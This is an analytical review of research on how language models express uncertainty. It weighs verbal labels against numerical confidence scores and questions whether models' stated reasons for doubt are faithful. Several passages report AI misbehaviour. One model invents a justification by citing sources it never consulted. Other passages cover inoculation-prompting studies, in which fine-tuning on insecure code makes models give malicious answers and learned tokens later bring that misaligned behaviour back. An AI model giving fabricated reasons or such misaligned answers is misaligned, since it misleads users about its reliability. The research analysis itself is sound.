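The main objection to such descriptions is that a model can write a fluent reason for its doubt whether or not that reason caused the doubt. In the Miyajima summary, Qwen2.5 72B justified 1988 as "the year most commonly cited in reliable sources", although it had consulted no sources. SaySelf's training data may also contain invented reasons, because GPT-4 was given only Mistral's responses. Those responses varied between Preston and Bell, but GPT-4 was guessing when it attributed this to confusion about voice acting.

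Xu and colleagues tested for this by having GPT-4 compare explanations with groups of sampled responses, on 100 questions from each test set. On five of the sets, SaySelf's explanations averaged between 7.4 and 8.6 out of 10, higher than any other method's. They averaged 5.5 on StrategyQA, where the true-or-false questions left few different responses to compare. The only worked example in GPT-4's instructions gives an explanation 9 points for being logical and "clear and well-structured", but a fluent, made-up explanation would also have those qualities. GPT-4 may also give higher scores to explanations that resemble the ones it wrote for the training data.

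Two doctoral students rated 200 cases with the same instructions as GPT-4, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with GPT-4's. The students and GPT-4 applied the criteria similarly, but the criteria don't separate a real cause from a plausible one. The better AUROC with explanations doesn't show that the stated reasons are real either, since naming alternatives could improve the confidence score even if the stated reason is false. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that the explanations would have the same problem.

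SelfReflect is a stricter test, but only of the alternative answers. It should detect that 1986 doesn't belong in the Miyajima summary. The remark about reliable sources would hardly affect which words the judge predicts, so the score probably wouldn't reflect it.

To test a model's stated reason for being unsure, researchers have to change the supposed cause and see whether the doubt changes. If a model attributes its doubt to two conflicting documents, for example, removing one of them should make it more certain. Fact-checking suits this kind of test because the evidence is in the prompt. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) presents CLUE, which finds passages in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict and steers the model to use them to explain its uncertainty. Across three models and two datasets, these explanations reflected the models' uncertainty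 more faithfully than explanations from a prompt that did not point to particular passages. Human raters also found them more helpful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites later work by Warren and colleagues in which people preferred explanations of uncertainty to a verdict with a number. But these ratings and preferences are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful, because an invented reason can seem just as helpful.

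When a model answers from memory, there are no documents to remove, but researchers can still change the question. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a training task in which a model proposes an edit to a prompt that will change its own answer. The model gets a reward only if the answer changes, and the reward is higher the closer the edited prompt is to the original. A fluent but false account of what the answer depends on would get no reward. In a similar task about uncertainty, the model could name a fact that would remove its doubt, and researchers could then add that fact to the prompt and measure whether it does.

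*U-Space* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty at each token from its internal activations, rather than asking the model for an explanation. This produces a map of where in the response the uncertainty arises, which could show that it begins at a particular name or date. A person would still have to work out why.

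## Why might a description help a model more than a number?

Dong and colleagues replace UAlign's numbers with phrases because they believe that raw numbers "lack semantic meaning". They attribute FAITH's advantage over numerical prompts to a preference among language models for meaningful labels such as "known" and "honest". But an advantage for FAITH's labels could have any of these causes:

- **Associations from pretraining.** The model has seen words like "know" and "honest" in a great many sentences before FAITH's training begins, and those associations may steer its answers.
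- **Fewer categories.** Four labels may be easier to learn from than decimals, whatever the labels are called. With decimals, the model has to discover for itself that 0.667 and 0.833 call for much the same response.
- **Easier prediction.** An estimator may predict one of four labels from the question more accurately than a decimal.
- **The kind of failure.** A description can distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that guesses differently each time. A single confidence score is zero in both cases.

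Only the first depends on the labels being words.

### Four labels contain less information than two numbers

FAITH computes its label from the consistency score and the semantic entropy, so the label can't contain any information about correctness that the two numbers lack. Let *Y* be whether the model's next answer is right, *S* the label, *C* the consistency score and *SE* the semantic entropy. Then

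$$I(Y;S) \le I(Y;C,SE)$$

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality still holds if the model also sees the question.

The label usually contains less information than the numbers. A question gets the label "Known and not Honest" whether one in six answers is correct or five in six are. Suppose 100 questions have this label, and the model's true success rate is 1/6 on half of them and 5/6 on the other half. With only the label, the best estimate for every question is 1/2, which gives an expected squared error of 0.25. Using each question's true success rate as its score reduces the error to 1/6 × 5/6, or about 0.14. The scores also show which 50 questions the model should look up.

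FAITH's labels separate consistent errors from scattered guesses, but so does semantic entropy, a number that UAlign already puts in the prompt. The need to tell these failures apart is therefore a reason to give the model two measurements instead of one, but not to put them into words. A description could add information if it drew on something else, such as the alternative answers, but FAITH's four phrases do not.

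If FAITH's labels work better than UAlign's numbers, they must be easier to use or easier to predict. The second explanation is consistent with the inequality, which compares labels and numbers computed from the same samples. In use, both methods predict these values with estimators, and FAITH's estimator doesn't compute its label from UAlign's predicted numbers. A predicted label can therefore be more informative than a predicted number if the number is much harder to predict.

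Learning to predict an exact score may well be harder than learning to predict a description, because neighbouring scores often differ only by chance. If a model's true success rate on a question is 0.25, six independent samples contain no correct answers 18% of the time, one 36% of the time and two 30% of the time. An estimator trained on exact scores has to fit this noise, whereas FAITH's rule treats one and two correct answers alike. The rule removes only some of the noise, since a single answer can still change the label.

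FAITH improved little when labels from fresh samples replaced the estimator's predictions, so better predictions would probably not help it much. Average precision (the share of "known" questions that the model answers correctly) rose from 73.79% to 75.14% on Llama 3 and hardly changed on Mistral. Dong and colleagues report no equivalent test for UAlign's numbers, which prediction errors may affect more.

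### Does the meaning of a label matter?

The earliest evidence comes from *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without further training. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the labels in these examples with random ones barely reduced performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format, the kind of text and the possible labels. When the model had no other way to know the possible labels, random English words worked significantly better than no labels.

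Reversing the labels is a harder test, because the examples then contradict the labels' usual meaning. A positive film review, for instance, gets the label "negative". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models went by the usual meaning, while large ones could follow the examples. Large models could also learn from unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar". *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMA and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels, so it does matter which label goes with which kind of example.

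FAITH's models have 7 and 8 billion parameters, so these results suggest that a label's usual meaning might well influence them. But those experiments used only the examples that fit in a prompt, while FAITH fine-tunes its models on tens of thousands of questions. With that much training, a model could probably learn what four labels predict even if they were arbitrary words like "foo" and "bar".

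The words' usual meanings might also mislead the model. In FAITH, having knowledge "but not honesty" only means that the model's answers vary, but in ordinary English it describes someone who is lying. If pretraining associations had a strong influence, the label might encourage deliberately false answers, and training would have to override those associations.

Research on *inoculation prompting* tests whether the meaning of a prompt matters during fine-tuning. Researchers add a sentence describing an unwanted trait to training examples that show it, then leave the sentence out when the model is used. The model then shows the trait much less than it would if trained without the sentence.

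In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which tends to make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions too. This side effect was much weaker when the training prompt described the model as malicious or said that its code often contained subtle errors. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not help, and neither did a meaningless string. Tan and colleagues suggest that an accurate description makes the bad code less surprising to the model, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behavior in general.

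Other experiments support this. Anthropic describes a companion study in which irrelevant changes to the training prompt had a much smaller effect than an explicit request for the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tested three models with 6.9 billion parameters, close to the size of FAITH's. A strong description of the trait reduced misaligned answers from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and descriptions worked better than placebos.

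Training can also make a label with no connection to the task work like a description, though not reliably. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5 7B to write in capitals when its prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish. Using "You are Bob" as the prompt during this fine-tuning suppressed the Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did, but "You are Alice" suppressed the capitals less well than the corresponding instruction.

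Part of the effect of inoculation doesn't depend on meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. These prompts suppressed at least some of the trained traits in five of seven set-ups, because a model can tie what it learns to any fixed text in its training prompts. In the set-up with capitalised Spanish, irrelevant prompts had the opposite effect. Riché and Warncke still think inoculation depends mainly on meaning when it works well, and that this is why it suppresses the unwanted trait more than the others. Their evidence is preliminary, with one training run for each result.

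FAITH's labels might work the same way. If the reference answers the model could not produce itself all carry an "Unknown" label, the model may learn to make things up mainly when that label is present, which would protect its answers to other questions. Any consistent set of labels could have this effect, whatever the labels meant.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, separate the effect of a label's meaning from that of its presence. They add a new token to a model's vocabulary and give it a meaning before fine-tuning. To do this, they adjust only the token's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent it in the model, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the unwanted trait. They then run the same fine-tuning without this step on two control tokens, one with the embeddings of the word "thing" and one with random embeddings.

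The control token copied from "thing" also became linked to the trait. Users could not type the token itself, but they could bring the trait back by typing something that looked like it. With the token that already had a meaning, none of 21 typed prompts about sports or finance raised the danger score, which runs from 0 to 1, more than 0.02 above the original model's. Prior meaning therefore helped here, but on the model OLMo it also reduced a trait that Africa and Holmes wanted to keep. That trait appeared in 15–49% of answers, compared with about 50% for the usual English prompt.

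Training can also make a model respond to a label regardless of what the surrounding sentence means. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) linked misaligned behaviour to a new token. Prompts that negated the training prompt often still brought out the behaviour, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. FAITH's labels may have the same problem, since "Known and Honest" and "Known and not Honest" differ by a single word.

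### Tokens that start without a meaning

Two methods from 2024 suggest that self-assessments don't have to be meaningful words, and that new tokens with no prior meaning can work too. In both methods, however, the model writes the token instead of reading it in the prompt.

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, add an "IDK" token, with random initial embeddings, and continue the model's ordinary pretraining. At each position, the model tries to predict the next token. If its most probable choice is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct token to IDK. The share that moves is

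$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1 - \frac{p(\text{correct token})}{\max_i p(i)}\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to a token, and Π is set to 0.5. Suppose the model gives "Sydney" 0.6 and the right answer, "Canberra", 0.2. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.6), or about 0.33, so the target becomes two-thirds "Canberra" and one-third IDK. Since λ never exceeds 0.5, IDK never gets a larger share of the target than the right answer. When the model's choice is right, an extra penalty discourages IDK.

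The table shows results for Mistral 7B as percentages. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are correct, recall is the share of all questions that get a correct answer, and F1 combines the two.

| Method | TriviaQA: precision | TriviaQA: recall | TriviaQA: F1 | PopQA: precision | PopQA: recall | PopQA: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
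| Threshold on token probability | 70.4 | 41.1 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Clustering sampled answers by meaning | 68.5 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 68.7 | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| IDK token | 72.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 32.5 |

On TriviaQA, the model with the IDK token declined about 28% of the questions without losing any correct answers overall. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, it lost more than 40% of its correct answers, and its F1 was lower than the original model's. Continued pretraining without the token barely changed the results, so the gain in precision came from the token and its training objective. The method failed on the two smallest models (70 and 160 million parameters), where recall collapsed.

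In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) use one token for "confident" and another for "unconfident". Both tokens' embeddings start as the average of the existing embeddings, so nothing distinguishes them before training. The model answers the training questions, and a program adds the confident token to right answers and the unconfident token to wrong ones. Fine-tuning then trains the model to predict these tokens, but not to produce the wrong answers. The model's confidence score is the probability of the confident token divided by the combined probability of both tokens.

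They used this score to decide which questions an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model should pass to the 70-billion-parameter version. The table shows what share of questions the smaller model had to pass to the larger one to match its accuracy (lower is better).

| Test | Confidence tokens | Token probability after fine-tuning | Confidence stated as a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 90% | 100% |
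| OpenbookQA | 49% | 70% | 75% |
| GSM8K | 65% | 70% | 92% |
| MedQA | 40% | 80% | 100% |

The confidence tokens were better at picking out questions for the larger model, but not always better calibrated. On MMLU, they had a better ECE than the fine-tuned model's token probabilities (0.040 against 0.081) but a worse Brier score (0.320 against 0.206). They also worked less well on unfamiliar questions. After training on OpenbookQA, the smaller model had to pass 70% of MMLU questions to the larger one, instead of 39%. Chuang and colleagues call the loss slight, but it seems larger than that for this model.

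These results show that a token doesn't need a prior meaning to become a useful self-assessment. Neither study trained the same model to write ordinary words instead of the new tokens, so meaning might still help. The numbers in the last column came from prompting alone, so the confidence tokens may have beaten them only because of the extra training. In Lin and colleagues' direct comparison, personal names did at least as well as words such as "high". But in all these experiments the model wrote the self-assessment, and a model that reads one might benefit more from its meaning.

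### An experiment to separate the explanations

Dong and colleagues compare FAITH's four phrases with UAlign's two decimals, which differ in wording, number of categories and difficulty of prediction. They report no version with digits, arbitrary tokens or swapped phrases, so their results can't show that the meaning of the phrases caused the improvement.

A better experiment would assign each training question to one of FAITH's four states and then train a separate model on each of these versions:

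| State | Phrase | Digit | Arbitrary token | Swapped phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, answers agree | Known and Honest | 3 | Token A | Unknown and not Honest |
| Knowledge, answers differ | Known and not Honest | 1 | Token B | Unknown and Honest |
| No knowledge, answers agree | Unknown and Honest | 4 | Token C | Known and not Honest |
| No knowledge, answers differ | Unknown and not Honest | 2 | Token D | Known and Honest |

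All four versions contain the same information. The digits are out of order because a scale from 1 to 4 would have some meaning of its own. Researchers should repeat the experiment with other assignments. Africa and Holmes's controls suggest giving the arbitrary tokens either random embeddings or copies of an unrelated word's embedding.

A fifth version would use UAlign's two decimals. Researchers should test it both with values measured from samples and with an estimator's predictions. The explanations then predict different results:

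| Source of the advantage | Digits and arbitrary tokens | Swapped phrases | Two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations from pretraining | Worse than phrases | Worst of the four | Worse than phrases |
| Fewer categories | As good as phrases | As good as phrases | Worse, even with measured values |
| Easier prediction | As good as phrases | As good as phrases | Worse only with predicted values |
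| The kind of failure | As good as phrases | As good as phrases | As good as phrases |

If the kind of failure matters, the phrases should also work better than the consistency score alone, divided into four bands, because those bands don't separate consistent errors from scattered guesses.

More than one explanation may be partly right. With measured values, the gap between decimals and digits would show how much the model gains from having a few categories, and the gap between digits and phrases would show how much it gains from the phrases' meaning. Researchers could also vary the number of training examples. If pretraining associations only help the model learn faster, the phrases should do clearly better after a few hundred examples, but their advantage should be smaller after tens of thousands. The swapped phrases should do badly at first and then catch up.

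Another useful experiment would be to train on the normal phrases and swap them only at test time. The model's answers should then change, unless it has learned to ignore the phrases.

The experiment would need to be fairly large, because the reported advantage of phrases over numbers on Llama 3 is only about two percentage points in precision. At a precision of about 74%, the standard error of the difference between two versions, each tested on its own set of *n* questions, is

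$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.74 \times 0.26}{n}}$$

With 1,000 questions each, this is also about two points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. Researchers would need about 7,500 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Testing every version on the same questions would reduce that number, but they would still need several training runs of each version to rule out chance differences between runs.

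## Do words beat numbers when the two are compared?

In the closest test, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned two models, once with FAITH's phrases in the prompt and once with UAlign's two decimals. They left out PPO and retrieval, so the main difference is the form of the self-assessment. On the kinds of question used in training, the phrases raised precision by about 2 points on Llama 3 8B and 6 on Mistral 7B. In a second comparison, in which models state their confidence to a user, words and numbers performed roughly equally.

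### What precision and truthfulness measure

Both metrics come from Xue and colleagues. They call a question known if at least one sampled answer to it was correct, and then sort the trained model's replies into right, wrong and refused. Here are invented results for 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 45 | 12 | 3 | 60 |
| Unknown | 2 | 30 | 8 | 40 |

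*Precision* is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly, which is 45/60, or 75%. *Truthfulness* is the share of all questions that are either known and answered correctly or unknown and refused, which is (45 + 8)/100, or 53%. The two correct answers to unknown questions don't count, because Xue and colleagues treat them as lucky guesses.

The metrics are closely related:

$$\text{truthfulness} = (\text{share known}) \times \text{precision} + (\text{share unknown and refused})$$

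In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.08 = 0.53. Dividing truthfulness by precision gives the share of known questions if the model never refuses an unknown question, and a higher number if it refuses some, so the ratio is an upper limit on that share.

On NQ-Open, the full version of FAITH on Llama 3 has a precision of 58.13% and a truthfulness of 27.58%, so at most 47% of the questions were known. A model that refused every question would have a precision of zero but a truthfulness of at least 53%, nearly twice FAITH's. Refusals could raise truthfulness a lot on this set, but FAITH gains little from them.

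### The closest test

The table shows the results after fine-tuning alone, as percentages. The training questions came from the first three sets but not from WebQuestions, a collection of questions people typed into a search engine.

| Model and test set | Precision: numbers | Precision: phrases | Truthfulness: numbers | Truthfulness: phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 78.76 | 81.24 | 56.68 | 58.77 |
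| Llama 3, SciQ | 75.87 | 78.85 | 47.65 | 48.65 |
| Llama 3, NQ-Open | 56.02 | 56.72 | 25.49 | 26.21 |
| **Llama 3, average of the three** | **70.22** | **72.27** | **43.27** | **44.54** |
| Llama 3, WebQuestions | 66.12 | 66.94 | 32.58 | 33.10 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 81.07 | 86.51 | 56.47 | 60.24 |
| Mistral, SciQ | 72.45 | 82.88 | 45.87 | 51.30 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 43.32 | 46.16 | 21.55 | 22.96 |
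| **Mistral, average of the three** | **65.61** | **71.85** | **41.30** | **44.83** |
| Mistral, WebQuestions | 55.34 | 51.99 | 36.87 | 41.77 |

Phrases did better in 15 of the 16 individual comparisons. The exception is Mistral's precision on WebQuestions.

Dong and colleagues report one score per version, with no repeated training runs or error bars, but the size of the test sets allows a rough estimate of the noise from the choice of questions. If the two versions had answered separate questions, the standard error of the difference in precision would be about 0.7 points on TriviaQA, which has 9,960 test questions, and 2.3 points on SciQ, which has 1,000. Llama 3's gain of 2.5 points on TriviaQA is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of questions, but its gains on SciQ and NQ-Open could be. Mistral's gains on TriviaQA and SciQ are far too large to be explained this way. These estimates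 don't include variation between training runs, which only repeated runs could measure.

On the first three sets, the ratio of the two metrics differs by at most 1.4 points between phrases and numbers. This suggests that the team scored both versions against nearly the same known questions and that neither version refused many more unknown ones. The phrases seem to have narrowed the know–tell gap, which FAITH is meant to close, by helping the models give more correct answers to questions they could already answer.

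On WebQuestions, Mistral's ratio is 66.6% with numbers and 80.3% with phrases. If both versions had the same known questions, the one with phrases must have correctly refused at least 7% of all questions, although FAITH's training includes no refusals. Otherwise, their known questions differed, and their precision scores are not comparable. FAITH's ratio on this set is 69.7% after PPO and stays there with retrieval, so the 80.3% looks like an anomaly. The mixed result is weak evidence about whether phrases help or hurt on unfamiliar questions.

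### What else differed

The phrases replaced two decimals with four categories, which may be easier for an estimator to predict and for a model to use. There was no version with arbitrary labels in place of the phrases, so these effects can't be separated from the effect of the words' meaning.

The headings may also have differed. FAITH's prompt introduces the phrase with "Self-Eval", while UAlign's abbreviates its measurements to "Conf" and "Entro". "Conf: 0.833" might be obscure to a model because of the abbreviation rather than the number. Comparing the phrase with "Confidence: 83%" would be fairer.

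Dong and colleagues write that they kept all other settings unchanged, but don't say whether these were FAITH's settings or UAlign's. The choice could affect the estimators' accuracy. Both methods train small added sets of weights instead of the whole model, and their size depends on a setting called rank. FAITH's estimator has a rank of 32, and UAlign's has a rank of 4. If the team kept UAlign's smaller estimators, the numbers in the prompt may have been less accurate than they could have been. They were probably still informative, since Xue and colleagues' predicted confidence had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82 on TriviaQA for the two models.

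UAlign's settings would also include "Sorry, I don't know" as the target answer for unknown questions, whereas FAITH uses the reference answer. A model trained on those targets might refuse questions it could have answered, which would lower its precision. But it would presumably also refuse many unknown questions, and the ratios show no sign of that.

Adding a self-assessment seems to have improved precision more than putting it in words instead of numbers did. On TriviaQA, ordinary fine-tuning without a self-assessment gave a precision of 70.80% on Llama 3 and 74.57% on Mistral. Adding a numerical self-assessment raised these scores by 8.0 and 6.5 points, and using phrases instead of numbers raised them by a further 2.5 and 5.4. The scores without a self-assessment are identical to those in Xue and colleagues' paper, so they probably come from a different set of runs than the other scores.

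Xue and colleagues also tested which of the two numbers matters more. Removing the confidence score from the full method lowered average precision by 3.3 points on Llama 3 and 4.3 on Mistral. Removing the entropy lowered it by only 0.6 and 1.4 points, and on Llama 3 it raised truthfulness from 43.71% to 44.25%. FAITH's labels keep only whether the confidence score is above zero, so they discard most of the information in the more useful score. The labels still did better than the numbers, which suggests that the models were not using the exact values well, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the meaning of the words.

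### More samples, higher truthfulness

Dong and colleagues repeated FAITH's training on Llama 3 with labels based on more samples per question. With PPO and without retrieval, average truthfulness rose from 45.34% with six samples to 48.82% with twelve, although they conclude that going beyond six brings no noticeable gain. The 3.5-point increase is more than twice the 1.3 points that Llama 3 gained from phrases.

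Much of this increase may come from the metric, because taking more samples makes more questions count as known. Correct answers to the newly known questions used to count as lucky guesses and earn nothing, but now they raise truthfulness. In the invented example above, if further samples made the two lucky guesses count as known, truthfulness would rise from 53% to 55% without any change in the model's answers.

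The TriviaQA results fit this explanation.

| Samples | Precision | Truthfulness | Truthfulness divided by precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 82.95 | 59.80 | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.36 | 63.55 | 75.3% |
| 10 | 84.01 | 63.79 | 75.9% |
| 12 | 84.36 | 64.65 | 76.6% |

If the ratio had stayed at 72.1%, the precision with twelve samples would have given a truthfulness of 60.8%. So about 1 point of the 4.9-point rise comes from better precision and the rest from the higher ratio. This assumes the team recounted the known test questions for each number of samples, which the paper does not state. If they kept the same set throughout, the models trained on more samples must have correctly refused more unknown questions.

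The number of samples also affects precision. Going from six to eight samples raised the average over the three familiar sets by 1.9 points, almost as much as Llama 3 gained from phrases. Dong and colleagues call one a clear gain and the other negligible, which is hard to justify when the two are so close.

### What PPO and retrieval add

The full version of FAITH outscores the full version of UAlign, but only part of the difference comes from the phrases. The next table shows how many percentage points each step added on average over the three familiar sets. These figures come from the scores on individual sets, because some of the printed averages are wrong. For example, FAITH's three truthfulness scores on Llama 3 after PPO average 45.34%, not the printed 45.69%.

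| Model and metric | Phrases instead of numbers | PPO in UAlign | PPO in FAITH | Retrieval in UAlign | Retrieval in FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, precision | +2.1 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3, truthfulness | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Mistral, precision | +6.2 | +4.2 | +0.6 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Mistral, truthfulness | +3.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

In FAITH, switching from numbers to phrases has a larger effect than both other steps. PPO improves FAITH more than UAlign on Llama 3, and Dong and colleagues credit their reward for the difference. They say UAlign's precision rose by 0.7 points, although their table gives 0.5. On Mistral, PPO apparently helped UAlign much more than FAITH.

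That reversal probably comes from the scoring. UAlign's full scores on these sets are identical to those in Xue and colleagues' paper, including a mistaken average for Mistral, so Dong and colleagues evidently copied them. The original scores came from a system that used ten samples per question instead of six. The score after fine-tuning alone is not in Xue and colleagues' paper, so it must come from a new run. The "PPO in UAlign" columns therefore compare experiments by two different research groups.

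The two groups also seem to have counted known questions differently. For Mistral on NQ-Open, the copied scores imply that at most 36% of the questions were known, while the share in the new runs is almost exactly 50%, with either numbers or phrases. A smaller set of known questions probably contains easier ones, which would raise precision. UAlign's precision on this set is 43.32% in the new run and 54.17% in the copied scores, and this difference accounts for most of the 4.2 points. It may also explain why Dong and colleagues found UAlign ahead of FAITH in precision only on NQ-Open with Mistral.

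Xue and colleagues' figures for Llama 3 on TriviaQA are also slightly inconsistent with each other. They report that 7,556 of 9,960 questions had a confidence of at least 0.25 before training, so at least 76% were known. But the precision and truthfulness they report imply that at most 72% were known. This makes differences of a few points between papers hard to interpret, even when the metrics have the same names.

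Labels from fresh samples, which no deployed system could compute, added only about one point of precision to the full version of FAITH on both models.

Amatya and colleagues got less favourable results for FAITH than its original paper reported, which suggests that the gains in that paper may depend on its test sets and scoring. However, they did not compare phrases with numbers.

### Percentages and phrases in front of an answer

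Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, made an earlier comparison in which the model writes its own self-assessment. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions from Llama 2 Chat 13B. They then trained the model to refuse a question if none of its ten answers was correct, and otherwise to give one of its correct answers with a prefix that expressed how often it had been right.

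In one version, the prefix was a percentage, such as "I'm about 90% confident to answer the question correctly". The second used five phrases, from "I'm really not sure about this, but" to "I'm absolutely certain that". The third trained on the same answers and refusals without a prefix. The fourth also had no prefix, but it used all ten samples and replaced each wrong answer with a refusal. If nine of ten answers were correct, the model learned from nine answers and one refusal.

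The team's *honesty score* compares the model before and after training. *Prudence* looks at the questions that the original model failed and the new one still cannot answer, and gives the share that the new model refuses. *Over-conservativeness* is the share of questions that the original model answered correctly and the new one refuses. The honesty score combines them:

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness}\bigr)$$

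A model that never refuses has a score of 50%, and so does one that always refuses.

The model was trained only on TriviaQA. Non-AmbigQA consists of search questions with unambiguous answers. For one of the other two tests, the team wrote 1,000 questions whose answers the model could not know, asking who wrote particular papers from 2023. For the other, they had the model generate 1,000 easy questions that it could answer. All figures are percentages.

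| Training | TriviaQA: honesty | TriviaQA: accuracy | Non-AmbigQA: honesty | Non-AmbigQA: accuracy | Unknowable questions refused | Easy questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 73.7 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| No prefix | 68.9 | 71.3 | 60.6 | 47.5 | 34.2 | 8.0 |
| Percentages | 74.4 | 69.8 | 67.5 | 47.0 | 87.3 | 5.1 |
| Phrases | 74.1 | 73.3 | 68.7 | 49.5 | 79.9 | 3.6 |
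| All ten samples | 75.9 | 68.9 | 70.2 | 44.3 | 86.2 | 9.4 |

Percentages and phrases scored almost the same on honesty on TriviaQA and Non-AmbigQA. Phrases preserved accuracy better, by 3.5 and 2.5 points respectively. Models trained with percentages refused more unknowable questions, but also slightly more easy ones. Both methods did much better than training without a prefix, so training on targets that reflected different degrees of confidence mattered most. The version with all ten samples had the highest honesty scores, although it didn't state any confidence.

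The accuracy advantage may not come from the wording. Yang and colleagues suggest that writing a prefix gives the model more computation before it answers, but both formats include a prefix. The percentage prefixes were also longer and came in many more variants, so the model had more to learn from the same 8,000 examples. The team tested only the phrases on models of other sizes and from other developers, so the direct comparison covers just one model.

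The honesty score doesn't measure whether the stated confidence is accurate. It penalizes a wrong answer no more heavily when the model says "I'm absolutely certain" than when it says "I'm really not sure". The comparison shows that either prefix can teach a model when to refuse, but not which one better helps a user judge how far to trust an answer.

As a baseline, the team also trained Llama 2 on reference answers even when the model did not know them, as FAITH does. The baseline's accuracy on the easy questions fell from 100% to 87.7%, while the models trained to refuse scored around 96%.

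### How scoring can favour words or numbers

Researchers need numbers to test whether stated confidence is accurate, so they first have to convert phrases into numbers. Wang and Zhang describe three common ways to do this: assigning each phrase a value from people's ratings, fitting values to a small set of questions with known answers, or asking another language model to judge each phrase in context.

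How researchers convert phrases to probabilities can decide which format does better. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It always states 90% when asked for a number and always writes "fairly confident" when asked for words. If people rate that phrase at 75% on average, the calibration error is 0.15 for the words and 0.30 for the number. If researchers instead fit the phrase's value to other questions on which the model was also right 60% of the time, the words have no calibration error. But the same fitting would also have corrected the number, by turning 90% into 60%. To compare the formats fairly, researchers would have to correct both or neither.

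Using people's ratings to convert phrases into numbers can make words look less informative than they are. If a model consistently uses "fairly confident" for answers that are right 60% of the time, the phrase is informative, but the model scores worse if the raters take it to mean a different probability. A judge model usually sees the answer along with the phrase, and may rate the confidence lower if it recognises the answer as wrong. The words then appear to contain information that came from the judge.

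The AUROC avoids some of this because it depends only on the order of the scores. As long as everyone agrees that "fairly confident" ranks above "not completely sure", the exact values don't matter. But words usually produce more ties. A model that states 82% for a right answer and 78% for a wrong one gets full credit for the pair, but only half credit if it describes both as "fairly confident". This puts words at a disadvantage if small differences between numbers are informative, although many models use only a few round percentages, which also produces ties.

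### Stated confidence in commercial models

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) avoided converting between words and numbers by scoring the two formats separately. They put the same 250 TriviaQA questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in different imagined situations. In one, the model played an employee trying to impress a boss, and in another, it played a suspect under interrogation.

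They measured the numbers by ECE and the words by Yule's *Y*. For *Y*, they sorted expressions into strengtheners, such as "certainly", and weakeners, such as "might". Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of right and wrong answers with a strengthener, and *c* and *d* the numbers of right and wrong answers with a weakener. Then

$$Y = \frac{\sqrt{ad} - \sqrt{bc}}{\sqrt{ad} + \sqrt{bc}}$$

*Y* is 1 if strengtheners appear only with right answers and weakeners only with wrong ones, 0 if there is no relationship, and −1 if the pattern is reversed. With 40 right and 10 wrong answers after strengtheners, and 20 right and 30 wrong after weakeners, *Y* is about 0.42.

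Across the tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the numbers reached 44%, and the link between wording and correctness ranged from perfect to reversed. The same model could do well in one situation and badly in another, even on identical questions. But these results can't show which format is better, because the two scores measure different things. *Y* measures whether the wording separates right answers from wrong ones and treats all weakeners alike, so replacing every "probably" with "I doubt it" wouldn't change it. The ECE depends on the stated confidence level, and it can be low even if the numbers don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

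The models also chose whether to use words, numbers, both or neither. Most used one format or none in a neutral situation, but they often used both in a strict hierarchy, such as a citizen addressing a monarch. The answers with numbers may therefore be a different sample from the answers with words.

Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 papers on verbalised uncertainty published since 2022. About 61% of the methods used numbers, which are easier to extract and score, and only 19% worked expressions of doubt naturally into the answer. They cite ten studies, including one by Tao and colleagues from 2025, as evidence that models prompted for their confidence state it poorly. Numbers have therefore been tested much more than words, so it is risky to conclude from the smaller set of results on words that either works better.

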